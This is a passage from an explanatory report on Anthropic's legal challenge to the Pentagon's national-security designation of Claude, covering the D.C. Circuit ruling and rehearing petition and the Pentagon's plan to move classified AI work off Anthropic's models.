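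Anthropic had also challenged the designation in Washington, under a different law, but lost. On 25 September, the appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating it as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and by 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

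*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon, without waiting for the outcome, was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Officials also described the first deployments of leading AI models tuned for military use. If the military directs that tuning, it will help decide which orders its AI agents tend to refuse, which a dispute over contract terms does not address.
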